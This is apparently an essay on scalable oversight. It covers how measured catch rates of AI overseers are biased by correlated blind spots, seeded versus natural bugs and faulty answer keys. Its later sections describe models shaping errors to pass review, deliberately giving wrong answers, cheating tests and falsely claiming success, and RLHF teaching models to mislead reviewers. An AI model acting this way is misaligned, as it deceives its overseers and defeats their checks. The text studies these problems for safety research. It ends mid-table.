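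Goel and colleagues found that more capable models, even from different developers, make more similar mistakes. To check whether difficulty explained this, they sorted questions by how many of their models answered correctly and computed the average similarity at each level. Similarity barely changed across levels, rising slightly on the hardest questions. The models were therefore similar even among questions of roughly equal difficulty. Because they measured difficulty with the same models, a mistake common to nearly all of them would count as difficulty, so the check may understate what the models share.

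Goel and colleagues also tested whether models acting as judges favour similar models. Nine judges, working without an answer key, assessed 39 models' free-form answers to up to 8,707 questions. Every judge accepted more answers from models that resembled it. This pattern held after controlling for the answering model's accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 (1 is a perfect correlation). It was generally weaker for the largest judges.

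A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher miss rate, because the judge may also have accepted more correct answers. But a model's acceptance rate and accuracy together give a rough lower limit on the misses. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, which got 41 percent right when the questions were multiple-choice. If Qwen2.5-7B was equally accurate in free-form answers, the judge accepted at least 51 percent of its errors. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B, which had 67 percent of its answers accepted and got 51 percent right, gives at least 33 percent. The true miss rates could be higher for both models, so the limits alone don't prove that the judge missed more of its relative's errors.

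### Checkers from another family

If similarity makes a checker miss errors, a different checker should help even if it isn't much stronger. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this by having one model answer a question and a second compute how probable that answer is under its own predictions, without judging whether it is correct. A low probability serves as a warning. They measured how often a wrong answer got a stronger warning than a correct one, where 50 percent is chance.

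On MMLU, the exam questions used by Bowman and colleagues, the checker's advantage in accuracy made no clear difference to how well it checked. The best pairs were models of similar size from different families. For example, Qwen-7B scored 90 percent when checking OLMo-7B. Despite their similar size, though, Qwen-7B was also about 15 points more accurate than OLMo-7B on these questions.

On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, stronger checkers did help. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 78 percent, compared with 59 percent for pairs with a small gap. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, the score fell to 42 percent, worse than chance. Mistral's uncertainty about its own answers scored much higher, at 85 percent.

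Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge that both models lack. Their method can also flag unfamiliar wording as an error, which may have contributed to the failures. One MMLU comparison supports their explanation more directly. The warning was about nine times as strong when only the answering model was wrong as on average in the other cases, which included questions both models got wrong.

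The models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters, and every checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked. The study therefore provides little evidence about the usual problem in scalable oversight, where the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees.

### Errors of omission

A blind spot can depend on the kind of error rather than the subject matter. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had altered others to omit a necessary step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the same explanations.

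| Explanation | People who reported an error | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound explanations, so they flagged missing steps only about 24 percentage points more often than they flagged errors that didn't exist. Park and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard for both people and models because noticing one requires thinking of what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is already on the page.

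Each scenario appeared with only one kind of alteration, so the comparison assumes that the groups of scenarios were about equally hard. Some readers may also have reasonably chosen not to report the missing step because they considered it too obvious to need stating. But the gap is large, and everyone was doing the same kind of task.

Omissions also seem to be common in practice. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify errors in ordinary explanations from the same six models, and humans checked a sample. Omissions were the most frequent kind of error for every model, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the explanations examined. The models' most common error was therefore also the one that people and models were worst at noticing. This produces a positive covariance between how often a kind of error occurs and how often it is missed, even if every task is equally difficult.

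### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

When a model gets a question wrong, it may get it right on the next run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, divide a model's errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a part that varies between runs, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

The distinction matters for oversight because running the model again can expose only the second part. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, the model gives the same wrong answer to 10 on every run, gets another 50 wrong a fifth of the time, and always gets the other 40 right. A typical run then contains 10 repeated errors and 10 variable ones. If an overseer runs the model twice and flags every answer that changes, it will catch at least 8 of the variable errors and none of the repeated ones, and it will also flag about 8 correct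 answers. More runs would bring the share of errors caught closer to 50 percent but never above it.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. On exam questions, programming tasks and safety tests, the share of the error that varied between attempts grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This suggests that resampling may help on long tasks, although an agent can't always repeat an action that has lasting effects.

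Repeated errors can become more common even as variable errors make up a larger share of the total. If the total error rises from 10 to 40 percent and the variable share from a half to three quarters, repeated errors double from 5 to 10 percent. Hägele and colleagues also found that, on easy tasks, larger models had a smaller variable share. Resampling would then expose a smaller proportion of the errors that remain.

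An overseer can also miss the same errors repeatedly. Park and colleagues ran a model checker five times on each of 50 explanations with a missing step. It identified the omission in 28.4 percent of runs on average, and it found 42 percent of the omissions in at least one of the five runs. If every omission had the same chance of detection on each run, that figure would have been 81 percent.

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a formula that fits this pattern. Let c be the share of errors that a given family of checkers can't detect at all, and let s be the chance that one check catches any other error. If a flag from any of n checks is enough to block an error, then:

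share of errors that escape = c + (1 − c) × (1 − s)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but c remains. Fitting the formula to the omission figures gives an s of about 67 percent and a c of about 58 percent. On this estimate, further checks of the same kind after the first five would have caught almost no more errors. The numbers are rough because they come from only 50 explanations, and in reality the checker probably has some small chance of catching the errors in c.

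Gutiérrez recommends lowering c by adding something new, such as a tool, independent training data or human expertise. Better instructions can also help. Park and colleagues raised the detection of omissions from 31 to 79 percent by giving the checker a list of error types to look for, while false alarms stayed at 20 percent. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90 percent but also raised false alarms to 50 percent. Part of this blind spot therefore came from the checker's instructions, not from a lack of ability.

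### An overseer with different knowledge

The correlation at fixed difficulty can also be negative. Suppose the overseer in the law and medicine example instead had current medical knowledge but was weak in law, so that its miss rates for the two subjects were swapped. Its average miss rate at each level of difficulty would be the same, but only 510 errors would escape instead of 770. That is also fewer than the 640 predicted from difficulty alone, because this overseer is best in the subject where the model makes most of its errors.

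Gemini played this role in the fuel example, as did any participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment who knew answers that the assistant didn't. Goel and colleagues found a related benefit when they trained larger models on smaller models' answers to 15 tasks, each with two possible answers. The larger models generally improved more on tasks where the two models were less similar, even after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy.

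The same data suggest that this advantage can be limited. After training on correct answers, the smaller models averaged 79.2 percent accuracy and the larger ones 86.3 percent. At least one of the two was right on 89.2 percent of questions. The smaller model was therefore right on about 21 percent of the questions that the larger one got wrong (2.9 of 13.7 percentage points).

When a question has only two possible answers, a smaller model that checked the larger one by comparing answers would catch the larger model's errors only where it answered correctly itself. It would catch 21 percent of them, whereas its overall accuracy implies 79 percent if the two models failed independently. Some of that shortfall must come from questions that are hard for any model, but these averages can't show how much.

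## How the choice of test errors raises or lowers the measured catch rate

To measure a catch rate, researchers need outputs they know are wrong. If these are a fair sample of the errors the model makes in use, the measured rate will be close to the target catch rate. They seldom are, because most ways of collecting known errors over-represent some kinds of error. An error that someone has already noticed is probably easier to notice than most, and one that a contractor wrote to fool a model is probably harder. The same overseer can therefore score very differently on two tests that use different errors.

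### Bugs that people found and bugs that people planted

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to read code and write critiques pointing out the bugs. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can find. The study's design is still useful because it included two sets of bugs with different origins.

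Both sets of bugs came from answers that ChatGPT had written for OpenAI's training data, each at least half Python code. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, in answers that a contractor had rated poorly with a clear description of what was wrong. For the seeded bugs, contractors added a subtle mistake to ChatGPT's code and recorded an explanation. They also ran a model critic on the edited code and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

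| | Natural bugs | Seeded bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the bug | ChatGPT | A contractor |
| How it entered the test | A contractor had noticed it | A critic usually had to miss it at least once |
| Average severity | Lower | Higher |
| Difficulty for human reviewers | Lower | Higher |
| Model critique preferred to a person's | 63% | Over 80% |

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even so, ChatGPT and CriticGPT each caught substantially more of the seeded bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

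The models' advantage was smaller on natural bugs, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63 percent of comparisons. That would be expected if the natural set left out bugs that people tend to miss. But the preference rates reflect more than how many bugs were caught, because raters also considered how concise and useful a critique was and whether it invented problems, which CriticGPT did more than people did.

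McAleese and colleagues found some evidence of the errors that the natural set leaves out. They ran CriticGPT on training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again and lowered its rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent received a similarly poor rating. The 24 percent counts only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some contractors may have believed a false critique, so these figures don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. But the first contractors probably did miss some errors, and a set made up of errors they had caught can't include those.

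### One overseer, three catch rates

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. An overseer has an 80 percent chance of catching each obvious error and a 10 percent chance of catching each subtle one. On average, the overseer catches 48 obvious errors and 4 subtle ones, a catch rate of 52 percent.

Now suppose researchers collect the 52 errors that one overseer caught and use them to test another with the same abilities. The second overseer catches about 39 of the 52, or 75 percent. Obvious errors make up 92 percent of this test, compared with 60 percent of the model's errors.

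Screening seeded errors lowers the measured catch rate. Suppose contractors plant obvious and subtle errors in the same proportions as the model makes them, but keep only those that the overseer misses at least once in three attempts. The overseer catches about half of the obvious errors all three times, so the contractors discard those and almost none of the subtle ones. The overseer's catch rate on the remaining errors is about 40 percent.

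The screen lowers the measured rate most for the overseer that did the screening and for others with similar blind spots. McAleese and colleagues screened bugs with ChatGPT and early versions of CriticGPT, which should have put the models at a disadvantage compared with people. The models still caught more of the seeded bugs than people did, and the disadvantage makes that result more convincing.

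Seeded errors can also be easier to catch than a model's own. If an experimenter changes one line of a correct solution, the other lines may still point to the right answer, and an overseer can notice the contradiction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that strong models instead tend to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. McAleese and colleagues checked for obvious signs of editing by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, but the larger ones may have just been better at finding the bugs.

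### From seeded bugs to a model's own

Most of CriticGPT's training data also contained seeded bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that a version without the final search step, which generates many critiques and selects the best, learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the seeded bugs. Relative to ChatGPT, it did better on seeded bugs than on natural ones. Testing it on more seeded bugs of the same kind would not have revealed these omissions, and the measured catch rate would have been higher than its catch rate on natural errors.

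In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues used competition programming problems with tests that showed whether each solution was right. For each hard problem, they sampled ChatGPT's solutions until they had one that passed and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques from a model did not significantly help them.

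This fall is evidence that people become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones on harder problems. A change in how readily they reject answers can't explain it, because they had to choose exactly one of the two solutions. The failed solutions were also the model's own, so none were selected because a person had noticed the bug.

The contrast with the seeded bugs is less clear because the competition experiment used an early critic, allowed it a single critique, and involved much harder code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power compared with the many attempts needed to solve the problems. Still, success on seeded bugs was a poor guide to how much the critic would help people with these errors.

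### Expert-annotated errors in five datasets

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of correct and flawed reasoning for experiments on scalable oversight. They obtained the errors in several ways:

- For medicine, they collected GPT-4's own answers to exam questions, choosing questions so that 80 percent of the answers disagreed with the key. Two clinicians evaluated each answer.
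- For graduate-level science, GPT-4 drafted deceptive arguments for wrong answers. Experts revised most of the drafts to make the errors harder for a non-expert to spot.
- For university-level mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 inserted errors into experts' solutions. The researchers reviewed every error and kept 95 questions out of 187.
- For programming, GPT-4 inserted bugs into programs that people had written. The researchers confirmed the bugs by running tests, and kept those that GPT-4 failed to detect when asked.
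- For law, surgery and the Lojban language, two GPT models wrote arguments for both possible answers to 113 questions. At least two experts then assessed each sentence.

The first four datasets allow a rough comparison of a model's own errors with seeded ones. The table gives catch rates for whole solutions, and the human rates come from individual experts.

| Overseer | Medicine, GPT-4's own errors | Science, seeded | Mathematics, seeded | Programming, seeded |
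|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 68% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 75% | 82% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Human expert | 44% | – | – | 98% |

Every overseer caught the smallest share of errors in medicine, where the errors were GPT-4's own. But the subjects differed too, and the medical questions were ones GPT-4 usually failed. The models also rejected 23 to 62 percent of the correct solutions in science and mathematics, compared with at most 6.5 percent of the correct medical answers, so their high catch rates on seeded errors don't show that they were better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

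The models also made some of their catches for the wrong reason. Llama rejected 68 percent of the flawed science solutions, but its explanation matched the expert's account of the first error in only 31 percent of them. For GPT-4o, the figures were 75 and 41 percent. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about where the first error is. Even a model that could compare the flawed solution with the correct one matched the expert only 74 percent of the time.

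Human catch rates vary too much between tests for a single one to reveal much about expert oversight. Experts who had to back up each verdict with test cases caught 98 percent of the programming bugs. A clinician caught 44 percent of GPT-4's medical errors and rejected 8 percent of its correct answers. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for the published version of *FindTheFlaws*, the best one correctly identified the error in 80 percent of the flawed medical answers, compared with 34 percent for the clinician.

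The proportion of errors in a test can also affect the catch rate if overseers know about it. An overseer who expects many errors may reject more answers, which would raise the catch rate above what the same person achieves in ordinary work. The evidence for this is mixed. Partway through the medical reviews, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20 percent of the questions. One clinician, who reviewed every question, agreed with the model 69 percent of the time before the warning and 58 percent afterwards. The other clinicians' agreement stayed at about 54 percent. The questions before and after the warning were also different.

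### Tasks without a trusted answer

Recchia and colleagues excluded 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had chosen the answer in the key. They could not tell whether the questions were too hard, the key was wrong, or the clinicians had learned different medical standards. The exclusion removed 95 of GPT-4's 255 apparent errors but only 2 of its 64 apparently correct answers.

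Removing 95 of the 255 answers could have raised the measured catch rate substantially. A clinician who caught 44 percent of the remaining 160 errors caught about 71. If all 95 removed answers were real errors and the clinician would have missed every one, the catch rate over all 255 would be 28 percent. If the key was wrong and GPT-4 was right in all 95 cases, removing them did not bias the catch rate. The actual effect is probably between these two extremes.

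Leaving out tasks without a trusted answer makes the measured catch rate too high if the overseer does worst on those tasks. In the earlier example of easy, medium and hard tasks, leaving out the hard ones would raise the measured rate from 51 to 76 percent. The overseer would be no better, but the test would no longer include the 500 errors on hard tasks, 70 percent of which the overseer misses. If researchers drop tasks for reasons unrelated to the overseer's performance, such as running out of money for graders, the remaining tasks can still be a fair sample.

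Sandwiching is prone to this bias because researchers have to choose tasks that experts can grade and agree on. But people want scalable oversight most for tasks that no expert can reliably grade. The experiment leaves out errors on those tasks, which an overseer weaker than the experts would probably find hard to catch.

Ease of grading affects the choice of tasks even in very hard tests. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours or more. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, the collection includes only problems whose answer is an integer or another expression that is easy to write down. A computer can check such an answer against a key, but experts have to read a new proof because there is no key for it.

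Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes how laborious grading proofs can be. Mathematicians spent two days at Harvard grading AI-written answers to research problems, though reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. They accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some answers were close to that threshold, so the final scores are slightly uncertain. Keeping only the undisputed proofs would give researchers a cleaner test of an overseer but would remove some of the cases that are hardest to judge.

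### When the answer key is wrong

A task's accepted answer can also be wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give an example from a set of simple arithmetic problems. Someone has 28 cookies divided equally among 14 bags. The question is how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

If a model answers 14, the key marks it wrong. An overseer who accepts the answer then appears to have missed an error. If the model answers 2, the key marks it right, and an overseer who accepts it has missed a real error that nobody counts. The overseer may also reject either answer, which gives four possibilities:

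| Model's answer | Overseer's verdict | What happened | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Accepts | Correct acceptance | Miss |
| 14 | Rejects | False alarm | Catch |
| 2 | Accepts | Miss | Correct acceptance |
| 2 | Rejects | Catch | False alarm |

Correct answers marked wrong usually lower the measured catch rate, because a good overseer accepts most of them and each acceptance counts as a miss. Wrong answers that match a mistake in the key aren't counted as errors, which raises the measured rate if the overseer tends to accept them. Suppose an overseer catches 55 of a model's 100 errors, but only one of the ten that match the key. The researchers will record 54 catches among 90 errors, a rate of 60 percent instead of 55.

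An overseer may well be worse at catching errors that also appear in the answer key, since a mistake that fooled the key's author could fool the overseer too. The same problem arises in sandwiching when the expert, the non-expert and the model share a misconception. The expert marks the wrong answer as correct, so it isn't counted as an error.

Vendrow and colleagues audited samples from 15 widely used benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. For 14 of the benchmarks, they could count two kinds of problem: 26 of the 3,062 questions had a wrong answer in the key, and 310 were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise badly written. These problems accounted for at least three quarters of the models' apparent errors on eight of the 14 benchmarks, but only 5 percent on high-school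 mathematics.

On 300 questions in the set that included the cookie problem, models averaged 18.8 apparent errors, of which only 4.3 remained after the audit. If an overseer caught 80 percent of the real errors and rejected 5 percent of the answers that only appeared wrong, its measured catch rate would be about 22 percent instead of 80. As models improve, real errors become rarer while the faulty questions stay the same, so the distortion grows unless researchers fix the questions.

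The audit was better at finding correct answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked correct. Vendrow and colleagues note that they would overlook a bad question if every model agreed with the answer key, so their count of bad questions is a lower limit. The questions it leaves out include those most likely to hide real misses. Corrections can also introduce mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their revised mathematics questions with another group's corrections and found one where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

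Harder benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version, released on 12 June. Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the original 350 problems, and it corrected 135 and removed 12. It removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier but only 5 of the other 300, which made the remaining set slightly easier, at least as measured by the share of problems from the hardest tier.

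Models' scores rose after the correction while their rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). This suggests the old version marked more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct, though part of the rise may come from removing problems that nobody could answer as written. If researchers had used the old version to test an overseer, they would probably have recorded many false misses and measured too low a catch rate.

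### Estimating the total from two reviewers

If nobody has a complete list of a model's errors, researchers can estimate the total by having two people review the same outputs and comparing what they find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first reviewer finds A errors, the second finds B, and both find the same M errors. If the two reviews are independent, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's errors as of all errors. This gives M/A = B/total, so:

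estimated total = A × B / M

The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is A divided by this total, which equals M/B, the share of the second reviewer's finds that the first reviewer also found.

In the example with 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, each reviewer finds 52 errors. About 39 of these are found by both reviewers, on average 38.4 obvious and 0.4 subtle. The formula therefore gives a total of about 70 errors and a catch rate of 75 percent, when the true figures are 100 errors and 52 percent. Together the reviewers find about 65 different errors, so the estimated total implies that about 5 remain undiscovered, when the true number is 35.

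The 75 percent is the same figure that the second overseer scored earlier on errors the first had caught, and for the same reason. Let c be the chance that a reviewer catches a given error. If both reviewers have the same chances, then:

estimated catch rate = average of c² / average of c = average of c + variance of c / average of c

The estimated catch rate is right only if every error is equally easy to catch. If some errors are harder to catch than others, the estimate is too high, even if the reviewers never communicate. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result for programs, applied to catches instead of failures. In the extreme case, where neither reviewer could ever catch a subtle error, the formula would give a total of 60 errors and omit the other 40.

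Reviewers with different strengths can make the estimate too low instead. Suppose the second reviewer catches 10 percent of the obvious errors and 80 percent of the subtle ones. That reviewer finds 38 errors, only 8 of which the first reviewer also found. The formula then gives a total of 247 errors and a catch rate of 21 percent for the first reviewer, whose true rate is still 52 percent.

Among the surgery sentences in *FindTheFlaws*, two reviewers both flagged 598 as flawed and disagreed on another 479. If they flagged equally many sentences overall, each flagged about 838, and the formula would give 1,173 flawed sentences and a catch rate of 71 percent for each reviewer.

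This figure is too high if both reviewers mostly noticed the same obvious flaws, and too low if many of the 479 single flags were false alarms. For 5 of the 55 surgery questions, one reviewer could also see the other's conclusions, which would tend to increase the overlap. Recchia and colleagues left the 479 disputed sentences out of their tests because they wanted reliable labels. Each reviewer therefore has a catch rate of 100 percent on the remaining flawed sentences, since a sentence counted as flawed only if both had flagged it.

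### The direction of each bias

Several biases can affect the same test, sometimes in opposite directions. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, choosing questions that GPT-4 failed may have lowered the clinicians' catch rates, while excluding 97 questions and warning the clinicians may have raised them. Correcting the result therefore requires an estimate of each bias's size as well as its direction.

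| Choice or problem in the test | Measured catch rate compared with the target |
|---|---|
| Using only errors that a person has already caught | Too high, especially for people |
| Keeping only seeded errors that a model has missed | Too low, especially for that model and similar ones |
| Changing one step in an otherwise correct solution | Too high if the other steps expose the error |
| Testing an overseer on the kind of seeded errors it trained on | Too high |
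| Choosing tasks that the model usually fails | Too low if those tasks are also harder to check |
| Warning overseers to expect more errors than in ordinary use | Too high if they reject more answers |
| Leaving out tasks without a trusted answer | Too high if those tasks are harder to check |
| Marking correct answers wrong | Too low if the overseer accepts most of them |
| Marking wrong answers correct | Too high if the overseer misses them more often than other errors |
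| Comparing two reviewers who find the same errors easy | Too high |
| Comparing two reviewers with opposite strengths | Too low |

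## Telling honest concentration from errors shaped to pass review

Correcting a test for these biases gives a more accurate catch rate, but it doesn't explain why errors escape. Suppose a model's escaped errors fall mostly where its overseer is weak. The tasks may be hard for both, or both may lack the same knowledge. Developers may have trained the model on the overseer's approval, which rewards a wrong output that looks right as much as a correct one. Or the model may know the right answer and deliberately give a wrong one that it expects the overseer to accept.

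Only difficulty and shared ignorance produce honest errors in the sense used here, which excludes errors that survived training because overseers approved of them.

### What each cause predicts

Researchers can compare equally hard tasks, replace the overseer, or change what the training rewards. The causes predict different results, though not always.

| | Difficulty or shared ignorance | Training on approval | Deliberate choice |
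|---|---|---|---|
| Compare equally hard tasks | Clustering disappears if difficulty is the only cause, but remains if the two share gaps in knowledge | Clustering remains, because training removed mainly the errors that the overseer caught | Clustering can remain, and some errors fall on tasks the model is able to do |
| Replace the overseer | An equally skilled overseer with the same knowledge misses the same errors, while one with different knowledge catches more | The new overseer catches more if its weaknesses differ from those of the overseer used in training | The new overseer catches more if the model expected different weaknesses, but the errors may change if the model learns of the replacement |
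| Change the training | The miss rate on a given task stays about the same unless the model's ability changes | The miss rate rises with more training on approval, and rises less if the reward is for correctness | No fixed direction, since the result depends on what the model is trying to achieve |

If a model's errors cluster where checking is hardest, even among equally hard tasks, difficulty can't be the only cause. The clustering could still come from gaps in knowledge that the model and its overseer share, from training on the overseer's approval, or from deliberate choice by the model. If a new overseer catches more errors in medical answers, for example, it may know more medicine than the previous one, or the model may have learned to satisfy the previous one.

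Even a miss rate that rises during training is ambiguous. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that stronger models made subtler errors on the same problems, so the rate could rise simply because the model improved. A better test would be to train two copies of a model to the same accuracy, rewarding one for reviewers' approval and the other for correctness, and compare their errors on the same tasks.

Showing that a model chose its errors deliberately requires evidence about what it knows and expects. Researchers could tell the model that a different person will review its work, while keeping the actual reviewer the same. Honest errors should not change. If the errors do change, that would not prove intent, because a model trained on approval may have learned to write differently for different readers. The case for intent would be stronger if the model reliably gave the right answer when it had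 no reason to mislead.

### How approval can shape errors without intent

Suppose a model answers equally hard questions in law and medicine and gets 40 percent wrong in each. Its overseer catches most of the law errors but few of the medical ones, and rejects 10 percent of correct answers in both fields. The developers then train the model to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions.

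| | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before training | 40% | 40% |
| Overseer's miss rate | 10% | 90% |
| Error rate after training | 7% | 40% |

Before training, the model errs equally often in both fields, so the covariance between errors and misses is zero. Training removes most of the law errors but leaves the medical error rate where it was, which makes the covariance positive even though the questions are equally hard. The overseer's catch rate over all the model's errors drops from 50 to 22 percent, although neither the overseer nor the questions have changed.

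Approval can also change which wrong answer the model gives to a single question. In the earlier example, the overseer misses answer A, a natural misreading, 80 percent of the time and answer B, an absurd answer, 10 percent of the time. Suppose the model starts by giving the right answer half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. If the developers again keep only accepted answers, and the overseer accepts 90 percent of the correct ones, the error rate falls from 50 to 33 percent. But A now makes up 89 percent of the errors, so the overseer misses 72 percent of errors, up from 45 percent. Errors that escape review rise slightly, from 22.5 to 24.1 percent of outputs, even though the model has become more accurate.

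Approval concentrates errors only to the extent that the overseer is worse at catching some kinds of error than others. If the overseer missed every kind equally often, filtering would reduce the number of errors without changing their mix.

Filtering can only select among answers the model already gives. Actual training goes through many rounds and might also turn an error the model almost never made into a common one, so experiments have to establish whether it does.

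### Misleading safety research without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, set deliberate choice aside and argue that the other causes are dangerous enough. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe, and assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument has four main steps:

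1. Before deploying a new agent, developers need a well-founded estimate of the chance that it is scheming.
2. Making that estimate involves *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what an honesty test implies about behaviour outside the test. Another is combining many results that rest on the same assumptions.
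3. Agents trained on flawed human judgements will make mistakes on these tasks, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.
4. Developers might deploy a dangerous agent before later experiments expose the mistakes.

Together, these steps could lead to the convincing but wrong safety assessment mentioned in the first section. The third step combines two claims that are not equally well supported. One is about difficulty, that these tasks are hard to do and to judge. The other is about optimisation, that training on human approval leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to catch.

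| Claim | Kind | Support that Bowkis and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| People judge some research questions badly | Difficulty | Argued from history, such as nineteenth-century physicists' belief in an aether that carried light |
| Models misbehave more on harder tasks | Difficulty | Measured in developers' tests of current models |
| Agents' research will become harder to check as they improve | Difficulty | Argued |
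| Training on approval concentrates errors where reviewers miss them | Optimisation | Argued |
| Continued training could make errors steadily harder to spot | Optimisation | Argued as a possibility |

The measurements Bowkis and colleagues cite include impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. These figures measure how often models misbehave, not how often reviewers miss it, and cheating and false claims are not clearly honest errors. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that models make more errors on hard tasks than to the claim that reviewers miss a larger share of them.

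The conclusion could hold without the optimisation claim. If a model and its reviewers are both bad at judging what an experiment means, errors will escape however the developers trained the model. The claim matters more for deciding what to do next. If it is true, a catch rate measured before training on approval will overstate the rate afterwards, and collecting more ratings from the same reviewers could make the problem worse.

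Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make some mistakes that no human researcher would. For instance, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model under test that it is being evaluated. A reviewer could miss this mistake because it is unfamiliar, even though it is easy to correct. Errors can therefore also concentrate where overseers miss them when no training on approval has rewarded those errors.

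Bowkis and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, where one reader argued that people will know AI-written research contains undetected errors and will trust it less. The main harm, on this view, would be wasted effort, since millions of AI-written papers would change researchers' minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones.

Discounting the research reduces overconfidence, but a single discount is wrong if errors cluster. In the earlier example, the overseer caught 60 percent of errors on easy and hard tasks alike, and 18.5 percent of all accepted answers were wrong, but the rate was 2.2 percent for easy tasks and 50 percent for hard ones. A reader who discounted every accepted answer by the average would trust answers to easy tasks too little and answers to hard tasks far too much.

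Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought part of the problem was easier to check than the paper implies, because engineers can measure which situations a test covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. The commenter conceded that this does not show how to combine correlated evidence or whether a test is relevant to alignment.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is also more optimistic about part of the work, because much alignment research consists of experiments resembling normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues would give more weight to the judgements within such experiments, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did. The disagreement is partly about how often errors in those judgements would show up in later results.

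### A measured case from 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training on approval affected the errors people missed. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, then adjusting the language model to score well on it. The language models in the study had about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, but few later studies have measured the effect on human reviewers so directly.

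One task used questions about long stories from QuALITY, a dataset Bowman and colleagues had also used. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

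The other task was programming, and reviewers had ten minutes per program. In a pilot study, reviewers had relied mostly on a few simple tests, so the researchers imitated their approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the tasks and their difficulty were the same in both measurements.

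| | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
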